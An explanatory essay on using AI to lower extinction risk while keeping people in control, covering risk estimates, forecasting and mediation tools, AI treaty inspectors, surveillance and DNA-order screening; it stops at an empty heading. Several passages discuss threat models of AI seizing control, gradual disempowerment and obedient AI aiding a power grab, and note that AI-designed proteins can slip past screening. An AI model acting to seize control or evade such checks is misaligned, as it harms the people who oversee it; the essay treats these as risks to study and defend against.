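# Using AI to Reduce the Risk of Human Extinction While Keeping People in Control

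## What would it mean to use AI against extinction risks and keep people in control?

Artificial intelligence (AI) appears in the literature on human extinction as both a possible cause and a possible safeguard. Writers who stress its use as a safeguard expect AI to spot dangers earlier, speed up research on protective measures and help governments agree on a response. Many also worry that people will lose control of their future if they hand too many of these decisions to AI.

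A hypothetical case illustrates both the hope and the worry. Every day, a city sends samples of its wastewater and airport air to a laboratory, which sequences all the genetic material in them and compares it with databases of known organisms. An AI system monitors the results. One morning it flags a virus that has no close match and whose share of the samples has doubled every three days for two weeks. Nobody has reported falling ill. The system recommends closing the airport and confining 300,000 people to their homes by evening.

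Metagenomic sequencing is a real laboratory technique. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Toby Ord described how it might detect a new pandemic before anyone has symptoms, by picking up the exponential growth of an unfamiliar sequence. The AI system and its quarantine are hypothetical, and the example raises the question of who decides. At that rate of growth, nine days of deliberation would mean roughly eight times as many infections. But if the sample were contaminated, the quarantine would confine 300,000 people needlessly. A health minister might weigh these risks and sign the order, or parliament might already have passed a law under which the recommendation takes effect at once. The engineers who set the alarm's threshold, perhaps years earlier, would also have decided, in effect, how many false alarms the city would accept for each outbreak caught.

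### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Extinction means that no humans remain alive. An existential catastrophe is an event or process that kills all humans or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the chance of one. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom arrived at the idea by sorting hazards according to how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He excluded a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style empire, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from them.

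Ord, a researcher at Oxford who wrote the 2020 book *The Precipice*, counts three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. If AI protected people from every plague and war but they permanently lost any say in how they lived, that could itself be an existential catastrophe through lock-in, where a state of affairs becomes practically impossible to change. So some losses of control should be prevented, just as pandemics should.

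Much of this writing comes from longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They single out extinction because it would eliminate every later generation as well as the present one. Bostrom proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. He called it a rough guide and allowed that other moral aims exist. People can care about the same risks without being longtermists. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview published by the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours (2026), Ord points out that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive.

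Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Aligned AI pursues what the people responsible for it intend. This definition doesn't specify who those people are, so a system that perfectly obeyed a dictator would count as aligned. Alignment also differs from human control, which is people's actual power to set AI's aims and to refuse, correct and reverse what it does. The quarantine system might faithfully pursue the city's wish to stop epidemics even if nobody in the city could overrule it.

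### How large the risks are, in one person's judgement

*The Precipice* gives the best-known estimates of the chance that each hazard causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. They are Ord's personal estimates.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
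| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks together, such as asteroids | 1 in 10,000 |
| Everything together | 1 in 6 |

The largest entries are all human-made, and together the human-made risks are more than a thousand times as large as the natural ones. Bostrom gave the reasoning behind that gap in 2002, before these estimates were made. Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be surprising if one wiped them out in the next century or two. No such record exists for technologies that are new or not yet invented. Bostrom added that a long record of survival may be weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to notice on a planet that an asteroid had sterilised.

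Ord wrote that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post by MichaelA (2020), finds even that margin surprisingly narrow. That seems right for most of these risks, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. MichaelA also notes that it is unclear what the 1 in 10 estimate for AI covers. Ord focuses on a system that seizes control. Elsewhere in the book he mentions a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future" and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems, but he doesn't make clear whether the estimate includes them. This matters here because the slow slide, which later writers call gradual disempowerment, is what people who rely on AI for protection have to fear.

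Ord has revisited his estimates but has not given new numbers. In the 2024 talk, he said that none of them had "moved that far". He thought climate risk had fallen because emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the standard scenarios, and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk had risen, with a war in Ukraine, the last big arms treaty between the United States and Russia due to lapse in 2026, and the field's largest donor gone. The changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. Covid had exposed weak institutions, but vaccines were developed within a year. In AI, Ord saw the race between large companies as bad but governments' new interest as good. In the podcast *#131 Toby Ord* (2025), he called the danger from AI "certainly less speculative now", while granting that some able people in the field still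 think it overblown. The table is therefore best read as one careful person's judgement from 2020, useful for little more than a rough ranking.

### State risk, transition risk and AI's two roles

State risks are dangers that accumulate for as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition. Nuclear war is one. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which, without any effort at deflection, is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is *r* and stays constant, the chance of getting through *T* years without one is (1 − *r*)^*T*. A yearly risk of one in a thousand therefore becomes a risk of about 9.5% over a century.

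A transition risk is the one-off danger of moving out of such a condition. The standard example is the chance that the first superintelligence is misaligned. Waiting ten years does not in itself add ten years' worth of this danger. The delay may reduce the danger if people use the time to prepare, but it may also do nothing or make things worse. The EA Forum entry therefore finds no general presumption for or against delay.

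Building superintelligence is a transition that could go fatally wrong. If it goes well, the result might reduce several state risks at once, for instance by detecting outbreaks early or by helping hostile governments reach an agreement they could verify. Delay prolongs exposure to these other dangers but also gives people more time to make the transition safer. Researchers have since built formal models of when building superintelligence is worth the risk.

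Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, in a collection Bostrom co-edited, already considered how AI could both increase and reduce global risk. Yudkowsky focused mostly on the danger, especially people's readiness to believe that they understand AI when they do not. There was no data from which to calculate the risk, so he expected ordinary biases to shape people's estimates. He advised engineers to assume that an AI will have absolute power, and to consider a design wrong if it would then hurt people, whatever safeguards surround it. On this view, safety has to come from the system's aims, because outside checks may fail against an AI much cleverer than the people doing the checking.

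A companion paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, covers more of the possible benefits. It starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that machines clever enough to improve themselves would keep improving until they far surpassed human intelligence. Yudkowsky and his colleagues hoped that, if the transition to such machines went well and the machines had the right aims, the benefits would include an end to diseases and a way to avert nuclear risks.

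Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its most influential form. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Unlike the gorillas, humans have the advantage of making the first move. The book also seems to be the origin of the distinction between state risk and transition risk, which Bostrom called "step risk". Under this distinction, asking whether AI is dangerous means comparing different kinds of risk, and people can make the first move too early or too late.

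### Choosing which technology comes first

Bostrom's 2002 paper had already proposed a way of acting on such comparisons. He argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential will probably fail somewhere, and that with something like a self-replicating robot the size of a bacterium, a single failure could cause human extinction. But governments and funders can influence how fast each technology arrives, and so perhaps the order. Bostrom therefore recommended speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first, a policy he called differential technological development. In biology, that would mean speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics while delaying the means of biological warfare for as long as possible.

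Perhaps surprisingly, superintelligence went on the list of things to speed up. Bostrom reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point whatever happened. Arriving before advanced nanotechnology, it could advise on policy and shorten the gap between the first destructive nanorobots and a working defence against them. Nanotechnology arriving first would do little to make superintelligence any safer. (He made a possible exception for the case in which people would rather reach superintelligence by copying human minds into computers, since nanotechnology would help with that.)

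The argument has two weaknesses. It assumes that the superintelligence will be aligned, since otherwise its advice could not be trusted. It also assumes that "at some point no matter what" is true, which Ord now doubts. In the 80,000 Hours interview he notes that intellectuals around 1900 widely expected societies to breed or engineer better humans as soon as they knew how. People gained the ability but mostly declined to use it, because they had come to think it wrong. He favours a moratorium on superintelligence, under which development would resume only if society found a compelling case for it.

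The 2002 paper also includes surveillance in its list of broadly protective technologies because it makes necessary rules easier to enforce. But surveillance also gives more power to whoever conducts it, a problem the paper passes over quickly. A technology can therefore reduce the risk of extinction while making it harder to keep people in control.

AI is also hard to classify because its use in biology can help both defence and offence. Ord's favourite protective technologies are metagenomic sequencing and cleaner indoor air, partly because research on them helps defence and hardly ever offence. AlphaFold raised the number of proteins with a known or predicted structure from about 50,000 to 200 million, and faster biology means faster progress on both cures and hazards. Ord also expects chatbots to enable more people to make a dangerous pathogen, unless developers remove the chatbots' ability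 to help. The principle therefore has to apply to particular abilities rather than to AI as a whole, for example by putting outbreak detection ahead of step-by-step help with virus design.

### Three levels of human control

Control over single decisions means that a person can approve or refuse a particular action, such as a quarantine. People delegate a decision when they let the AI make it or carry it out. Control over the system means that people can set and correct its aims and shut it down. Control over AI development as a whole means that people can decide which abilities companies build, how fast they build them, and whether anyone builds superintelligence. Human oversight is the practice of having people monitor, approve or override particular AI actions. It works mostly on single decisions and is only one means of control.

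In the quarantine case, the minister could easily keep control over single decisions while losing most of the control over the system. Suppose the minister must sign every order, and does read them. Over ten years, however, the city has closed its old disease-reporting offices, and only the supplier can change what the AI treats as an emergency. The minister can refuse tonight's quarantine but cannot correct the system's aims, and could switch it off only by leaving the city unable to detect the next outbreak.

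Another city's council might set the alarm threshold in public, audit the results each month, keep a human reporting network running and practise turning the AI off. It might then let airport closures take effect automatically, without an official's approval, because an hour's delay may matter. Residents there arguably have more control than in the city where the minister signs everything, though travellers stranded by a closure may not feel that they do.

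It also matters who controls the AI. Ord warns in the podcast that a leader could use obedient AI to seize or keep power. If only the president can set the quarantine system's aims, the system is fully under human control, but the president could use it to confine an opposition district on the pretext of an outbreak. Ord warns more generally that some remedies for one AI danger make another worse. A system that always obeys its owner is less likely to take over by itself, but it is also more useful to an owner who wants to take over.

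Finally, neither city has much say over how AI is developed. Both councils might want AI that can detect viruses ten years before AI that can design them, but competing companies elsewhere determine the order. Ord would let humanity at large decide whether to build superintelligence, and thinks building it would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity found it desirable. A worldwide moratorium of the kind he wants would give people a large measure of control over development, but it would not help the minister who has stopped reading the quarantine orders before signing them.

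## Can AI help people foresee dangers and agree on a response?

The minister in the quarantine example needs a good estimate of what the virus will do, and then needs hospitals, airlines and neighbouring governments to cooperate with the response. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt think AI could help with both. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, they call rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today. They also argue that certain uses of AI could greatly lower that risk, and that people can make those uses available sooner.

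Three kinds of AI tools look promising. Epistemic tools help people understand what is happening and what is likely to happen next. They include forecasting systems, automated fact-checkers and perhaps AI that helps with hard questions in moral philosophy. Coordination tools, such as negotiation software and automated treaty inspectors, help groups reach agreements and keep them. Risk-targeted tools address a single hazard, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or automating research on AI safety. Epistemic and coordination tools have the widest reach because they would help with nearly any danger, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

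### Putting the protection ahead of the threat

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think a determined effort might advance commercially obvious tools by only weeks or months, because companies will build most valuable applications soon after they become possible. For tools with weaker commercial incentives, the gain could be many months or even years, though they don't expect it to reach decades for any tool.

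Their case depends on the order in which threats and protections arrive. Suppose AI that can design a dangerous virus arrives in June, and software that reliably catches orders for its DNA arrives in August. Bringing the software forward by three months would close the gap. If the gap were two years, the same speed-up would still leave a gap of 21 months. Small speed-ups therefore matter most when threats and protections arrive close together, as they may when AI is improving fast. This applies differential technological development to particular uses of AI.

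The essay describes four ways to get a tool built and used sooner. The first is to collect the data it needs to learn from and write tests of how well it does the job. Developers tend to improve whatever they can score, so a benchmark for negotiation would encourage them to make AI better at it. The second is to build on existing models, through extra training or through scaffolding, which is software that breaks a task into steps and connects the model to other programs. The third is to reserve computing power for protective work. As AI does more of the research, whoever allocates the chips will increasingly determine which tools improve fastest, so it may be worth persuading companies and governments now to set aside a share. The fourth, which has little to do with AI itself, is to make tools easier to adopt. A good interface, a trusted brand or a ministry that has already worked out how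 it would use a forecasting system can shorten the delay between a tool working and anyone relying on it.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) acknowledges that efforts to build these tools could come to nothing. Investors may already have taken the best opportunities, charitable money may displace commercial money, and a new generation of models may make last year's work worthless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. The paper therefore favors tools that the market neglects, and prefers assembling good datasets to tuning software for one model.

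They suggest that perhaps 30% of people in the existential risk field should make such tools a focus now, and that more than half could easily be working on them by the time the tools are a big deal. They give no calculation for the 30%, so it is probably better evidence of the direction they want the field to move in than of the right number.

This work might make AI in general, including dangerous kinds, arrive sooner. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's answer depends on the tool. Negotiation software is peripheral to core AI research. It could speed up AI by adding to the excitement and attracting investment, or slow it by drawing talented people away from more central work, and the net effect is probably very small. Automated research is a harder case, since a system that speeds up safety research may speed up other AI research too. For this case, they would compare the benefit of having the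 tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would have been if advanced AI had come later. That seems the right comparison, but they don't attempt it for any actual tool. It is hardest to make for automated safety research, where both the benefit and the lost preparation could be large.

They also prefer speeding up good applications to slowing down bad ones, because anyone can do it without a consensus and few people will object. That is true, but a firm can also build tools for fraud or repression without a consensus.

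### How an AI forecast would work

A later series, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), describes products that people could start building now. Its instalment on strategic awareness opens with a forecasting tool that people could query like a search engine.

A user types in a vague question, and the tool turns it into several precise questions with checkable answers. The minister's "how bad will this get?" might become "will the city's hospitals admit more than 500 patients with this virus by 1 March?" For each one, the tool finds a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and starts from how often the outcome occurred among them. It then searches for evidence specific to the present case and produces a probability. Finally, it explains the result, including how the precise questions may differ from what the user wanted to know. Once events settle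 the questions, developers can score the forecasts and train the system on its own record.

A second proposed tool would explore the possible consequences of a decision. AI models would play the main actors, another model would act as "game master" and judge the effect of each move, and the system would run the scenario hundreds of times. It is much harder to tell whether this tool works, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a bias in the game master would distort every run.

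### How well AI forecasts now

The latest direct comparison with human experts comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, gave probabilities for the same future events. The organisers combined the ten best bots into one team and the Pros into another. The table shows the bots' average score per question against the Pros, where zero is a tie.

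| Season | Bot team's score | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scale is logarithmic, so on yes-or-no questions a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, and −0.26 means about 0.26% lower. The p-value for the summer gap was 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. Four of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot.

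A second comparison uses "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to evaluate the reasoning behind them. On questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, it ranked above the median of the superforecasters' forecasts.

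Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputed this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and revise. The Institute concedes that its statistical adjustment for the old baseline grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices, because the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. An analysis by Dominus (2026) offers some support for this. After a correction for multiple tests, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026 had beaten the market price they were given. But the superforecasters hadn't beaten it either, so the market questions are a poor way to distinguish AI systems from superforecasters.

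The complaint about old baselines doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, because the Pros answered live questions in the same season as the bots. So by the end of 2026, AI forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions whose answers become known within months.

To prevent a catastrophe, people mostly need forecasts of what would happen under different choices. A government deciding whether to close an airport, for example, needs to know what will happen if it does and if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on plain ones. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead people about causes. Cities that close their airports may have more deaths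 afterwards only because they closed them during the worst outbreaks. To measure how well AI distinguishes causation from correlation, the Institute's researchers are using a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

Forecasts of AI progress have been worse still. Alexander says that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. This is awkward for Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, who want foresight about AI more than about anything else. Forethought acknowledges that past cases are least helpful for some of the most important questions.

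### From a good forecast to a better decision

An accurate forecast helps only if people make better decisions with it, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026) ran a preregistered experiment, fixing their plan before collecting data, in which 348 participants made strategic decisions under time pressure. They found that using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, led people to consider more factors but think less deeply about how they fitted together. The participants also felt more overloaded with information, and their foresight did not improve. The journal received the paper in May 2025, so the experiment used models much weaker than today's. A stronger model might give better advice, but it could also produce even more material for a hurried person to read.

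The results look quite different when AI judges alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) had language models compare business ventures two at a time and rank them by how much money they would raise. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual outcome, compared with 0.04 to 0.45 for the human judges (346 experienced managers and three trained investors). Combining people with AI did no better than using the best model alone.

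Picking promising ventures is very different from judging whether a border clash will turn into a nuclear war. Still, the two experiments together suggest that AI may improve foresight mainly when people delegate the judgement to it, and much less when they use it to aid their own thinking. The minister could accept the AI's probability and still make the decision, but making it becomes harder if the minister has no independent grounds for thinking the probability wrong.

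de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, suggests a better way to use the tools. A forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, he thinks the real challenge may now be what to do with accurate forecasts, because a single probability rarely tells a decision-maker why something is likely or what would change it. Human experts take too long and cost too much to answer dozens of follow-up questions. An AI can answer them in an afternoon, which would at least let the minister probe the forecast before relying on it.

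### Finding common ground

People who foresee the same dangers may still disagree about how to respond. The best-tested tool for helping them agree is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with groups in Britain discussing social and political issues.

Each participant first writes an opinion. One language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how strongly people would endorse each draft. The participants read and criticise the most promising statement, and the machine then revises it. For comparison, human mediators wrote statements from the same kind of material.

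In experiments by Tessler and colleagues with 5,734 participants in total, people rated the AI mediator's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than the human mediators'. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a little over 56% of participants favoured the AI's version. Groups were less divided after the mediation, whereas reading one another's opinions did not bring people closer.

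A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), reports that the machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but that after the round of criticism it gave the minority too much weight. Some people may welcome that as a protection for dissenters, but in a vote on a quarantine it would also reward whoever complained most. The scholar Volpe objects on philosophical grounds that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus, and that a machine which searches for the statement most people will endorse may cut short the arguing through which people make up their minds.

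The machine also requires people to do a lot of reading and writing, which limits how many will take part. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to remove that burden by giving each person an AI representative to deliberate on their behalf. Millions of people could then be represented in a debate about pandemic rules. But in the 2024 experiments, people changed their views while taking part, and someone whose representative does all the arguing may never hear the reasons that persuaded others.

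### Bargaining through AI, and checking the bargain

While mediation looks for wording that people can accept, negotiation involves trades, and each side usually has something to hide. Forethought imagines software that could use confidential information to find complicated bargains in minutes. Each side would tell its own AI delegate what it wants and how much it would give up. The delegates would pass this to a neutral mediating system, which would search thousands of possible packages for ones that every side prefers to no deal. The delegates would take the best ones back to the people they represent, who could accept, refuse or add information.

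Two AI companies might each be willing to pause a risky project, one for up to six months and the other for up to nine, but neither wants to look weak by admitting it first. An AI mediator could propose six months without disclosing either limit. But each company might get better terms by lying to the mediator about its limit. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when two traders' valuations are private and it is uncertain whether a deal would benefit both, no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal and keep both sides honest without a subsidy. AI doesn't change this result, but it can search far more combinations of terms than a human diplomat could, so it may find deals good enough that both sides would accept them despite some bluffing.

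An agreement is unlikely to last if neither side believes that the other will keep it. Inspections help, but governments and companies resist them because inspectors learn secrets. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest using an AI inspector that can be trusted not to leak what it sees. Suppose two countries agree not to train any AI system with more than a set amount of computing power. They would first agree that the inspector should check whether any data centre exceeded the limit that month. Each country would then give the inspector access to its chip records, electricity use and software logs inside a sealed computer. The inspector would look for gaps and signs of tampering, request missing records, and send the other country only a yes or no and how confident it was that it had seen everything. The computer would then erase the data.

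Both countries must be able to confirm that the sealed computer runs the agreed program and has no hidden way of sending information out. The inspector must also recognise forged records, which another AI may have produced. Even a yes-or-no answer reveals a little information, so a country that could ask thousands of well-chosen questions might piece together the secrets the arrangement was meant to protect.

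False alarms are another problem. If an AI inspector caught 90% of violations but wrongly accused an honest country 5% of the time, and countries cheated in 2% of months, only about 27% of its alarms would be genuine. The treaty would therefore need a second, more intrusive check before anyone imposed sanctions. Today's AI is not reliable enough for full treaty inspection. Company audits and legal disclosure would be safer places to learn, since a mistake there wouldn't start an arms race.

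### When the parties want different things

Sceptics may reply that governments and companies often understand a danger but keep creating it because they profit from it. A simple model of an AI race helps show how far this is true. In the model, two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each company does better by racing, so both race, although both would prefer that they both slow down.

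A treaty could add an inspector who detects cheating with probability *d* and a penalty worth *L* points. A company that cheats can then expect 4 − *dL* points, while one that complies gets 3, so the treaty holds if *dL* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2 points, the inspector must catch more than half of all violations. AI could raise *d* considerably, but it doesn't by itself raise *L*, which depends on somebody being able and willing to cut off chips, money or markets.

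Suppose instead that one company is confident of winning, so the race is worth 3.5 points to it and 0.5 to its rival. The leader will refuse a treaty to slow down that is worth 3 to each company, even with a perfect inspector. The treaty still has a higher combined value, 6 points against 4, so a negotiation tool could look for a side payment. If the rival gives the leader money or technology worth 1 point, the leader gets 4 and the rival gets 2, which is more than either would get from racing. No such payment exists if the leader wants above all to be the only power with superintelligence.

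The objection therefore holds for some conflicts but not others. AI could help when mistrust, secrecy or complexity blocks a deal that everyone would want, but it could help much less when one side wants to dominate the other. Forethought accepts that very deep disagreements about values might remain even in the world it hopes for. The Habermas Machine experiments don't show which kind of conflict matters more, because participants discussed public policy without having to give up territory, profits or power.

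### When a small group coordinates best

Conspirators also need to foresee events, find allies and trust one another's promises. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help small cliques gain power over everyone else and keep it. A confidential mediator that lets two governments explore peace terms would also let a dozen officers find out who would join a coup, without any of them speaking first. Tools for making binding commitments can let people extort concessions by making credible threats. They could also make a bad choice permanent, which is a form of lock-in.

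Forecasting tools pose a less obvious version of the problem. If spending more on computing power keeps improving forecasts, the richest users will have the best ones and can use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought wants the tools distributed broadly for this reason. It thinks they would do more good than harm, but says this is a judgement call. However, Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialist forecasting systems, so the public soon gets what the specialists had. Still, six months may be long enough for a coup, and a government could keep its best system secret for longer.

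Some tools also benefit society more than others when everyone can use them. A good fact-checker would make lying harder for everyone, including officials. A perfectly confidential coordination service would help the public organise against a coup, but it would also help plotters plan one in secret. It therefore seems sensible to favour tools that work in the open, and to demand much more evidence of safety before releasing tools that work in secret.

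### When protection means watching everyone

Secrecy is most dangerous when one person or a very small group can cause a catastrophe. Bostrom explored this possibility in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but it can't undo an invention.

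His main example is a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from ordinary materials. Cities might not have survived for long. In reality a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large organisations can produce, but nobody knew this before physicists worked it out.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing acts that nearly everyone condemns, no global authority can reliably solve the most serious problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that some would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom also considered technologies that tempt states to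 strike first, lead millions of people each to do a little damage, or cause disaster by accident. Surveillance of individuals mainly addresses the danger of highly destructive weapons that individuals or small groups could easily make.

Arithmetic shows why it would have to be so thorough. Suppose a million people could make the weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to use it in any year. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If the police stopped 99 in every 100 attempts, the yearly risk would fall to about 1%. Because this is a state risk, it would still build up to about 63% over a century.

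Bostrom therefore imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and alerts a human officer when someone seems to be preparing a forbidden act. Without AI, such a system would need a huge number of human watchers. Bostrom presented it as what safety might require if the hypothesis is true, which he did not claim to know, and he recognized that a despot could use it to make tyranny permanent.

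Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope for a gentler approach, which they call structured transparency. Much like the treaty inspector, AI would check that nobody was building extremely destructive weapons and reveal nothing else about the people it monitored. No human officer would have to watch people at home, but the question of who decides what the AI looks for would remain. A government that could add a new pathogen to the list of forbidden projects overnight could also add a newspaper it wanted to ban, and outsiders might have trouble finding out because the system keeps its data confidential. Citizens would need some way to inspect the list, challenge an alarm and shut the system down, but a determined attacker could exploit each of these powers. A vulnerable world would also need less surveillance if it had better defences. If vaccines, clean air and early detection could contain an engineered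 virus, the police could miss a few attempts without causing a catastrophe.

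## Can AI speed up the science that protects against extinction?

Better vaccines, cleaner air and earlier detection would make a dangerous virus easier to survive, and AI might speed up the science they depend on. Engineered pandemics are a good test of whether AI can help because only unaligned AI ranks above them in Ord's table of risks, and researchers understand fairly well what a defence would involve.

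Defending against a pathogen takes several steps. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences. If a pathogen spreads anyway, people have to detect it, develop a test, design drugs and vaccines, try them on volunteers, manufacture them and deliver them to billions of people. AI can shorten some of these steps far more than others.

### A century of biology in a decade

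The best-known optimistic forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can direct laboratory experiments. He guesses that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, biology would make the progress that would have taken human scientists 50 to 100 years.

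Amodei estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once. Amodei concludes that enough AI systems working as talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

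Amodei doubts that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, and he lists several limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. Clean data are scarce. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, and intelligence can't change the laws of physics. Laws, habits and governments also hold back inventions that work. He expects AI to get around some of these limits over time, for example by finding laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals.

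He acknowledges that the tenfold figure is a guess. It also relies on hindsight. CRISPR looks like an obvious missed opportunity now, but biologists in the 1980s had many other curiosities to pursue, most of which led nowhere. Cleverer researchers would help enormously if scientists mainly lack ideas, but less if they mainly lack the experiments that separate good ideas from bad ones.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade, and many kinds of new challenges with it. Differential technological development would matter even more at that speed.

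### Checking orders for DNA

A biologist who wants a particular gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it back. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz call this step a choke point because it turns a digital design into physical material. Many suppliers therefore run software that compares each order with known hazards, and their staff can investigate any match.

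This comparison works best when an order closely resembles something on the list, but AI can now design proteins with unfamiliar sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues (2025), in *The Paraphrase Project*, worked with four DNA companies to test how well the screening software handled such sequences. They found that it needed improvement, then wrote and distributed updates. The updated software was much better at flagging altered versions of dangerous proteins, especially those most likely to keep their function. *Science* published the results.

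The project shows that defenders can find and repair a weakness themselves fairly quickly. But it dealt with variants of known hazards, and one scientist told the Science Media Centre that predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous will be much harder. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a set of proposals from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a standard AI-based screening system for the whole industry, because current practice is uneven and screening lists will probably miss more over time.

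Software for screening DNA orders protects people only if suppliers use it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei noted that no federal rule in the United States required suppliers to screen their orders. He cited a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. According to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, executive orders by Presidents Biden and Trump made federal research funding conditional on buying from companies that screen. That condition doesn't cover private buyers, and an attacker needs only one careless supplier. AI has probably done more than legislators to improve screening.

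### Noticing an outbreak and testing for it

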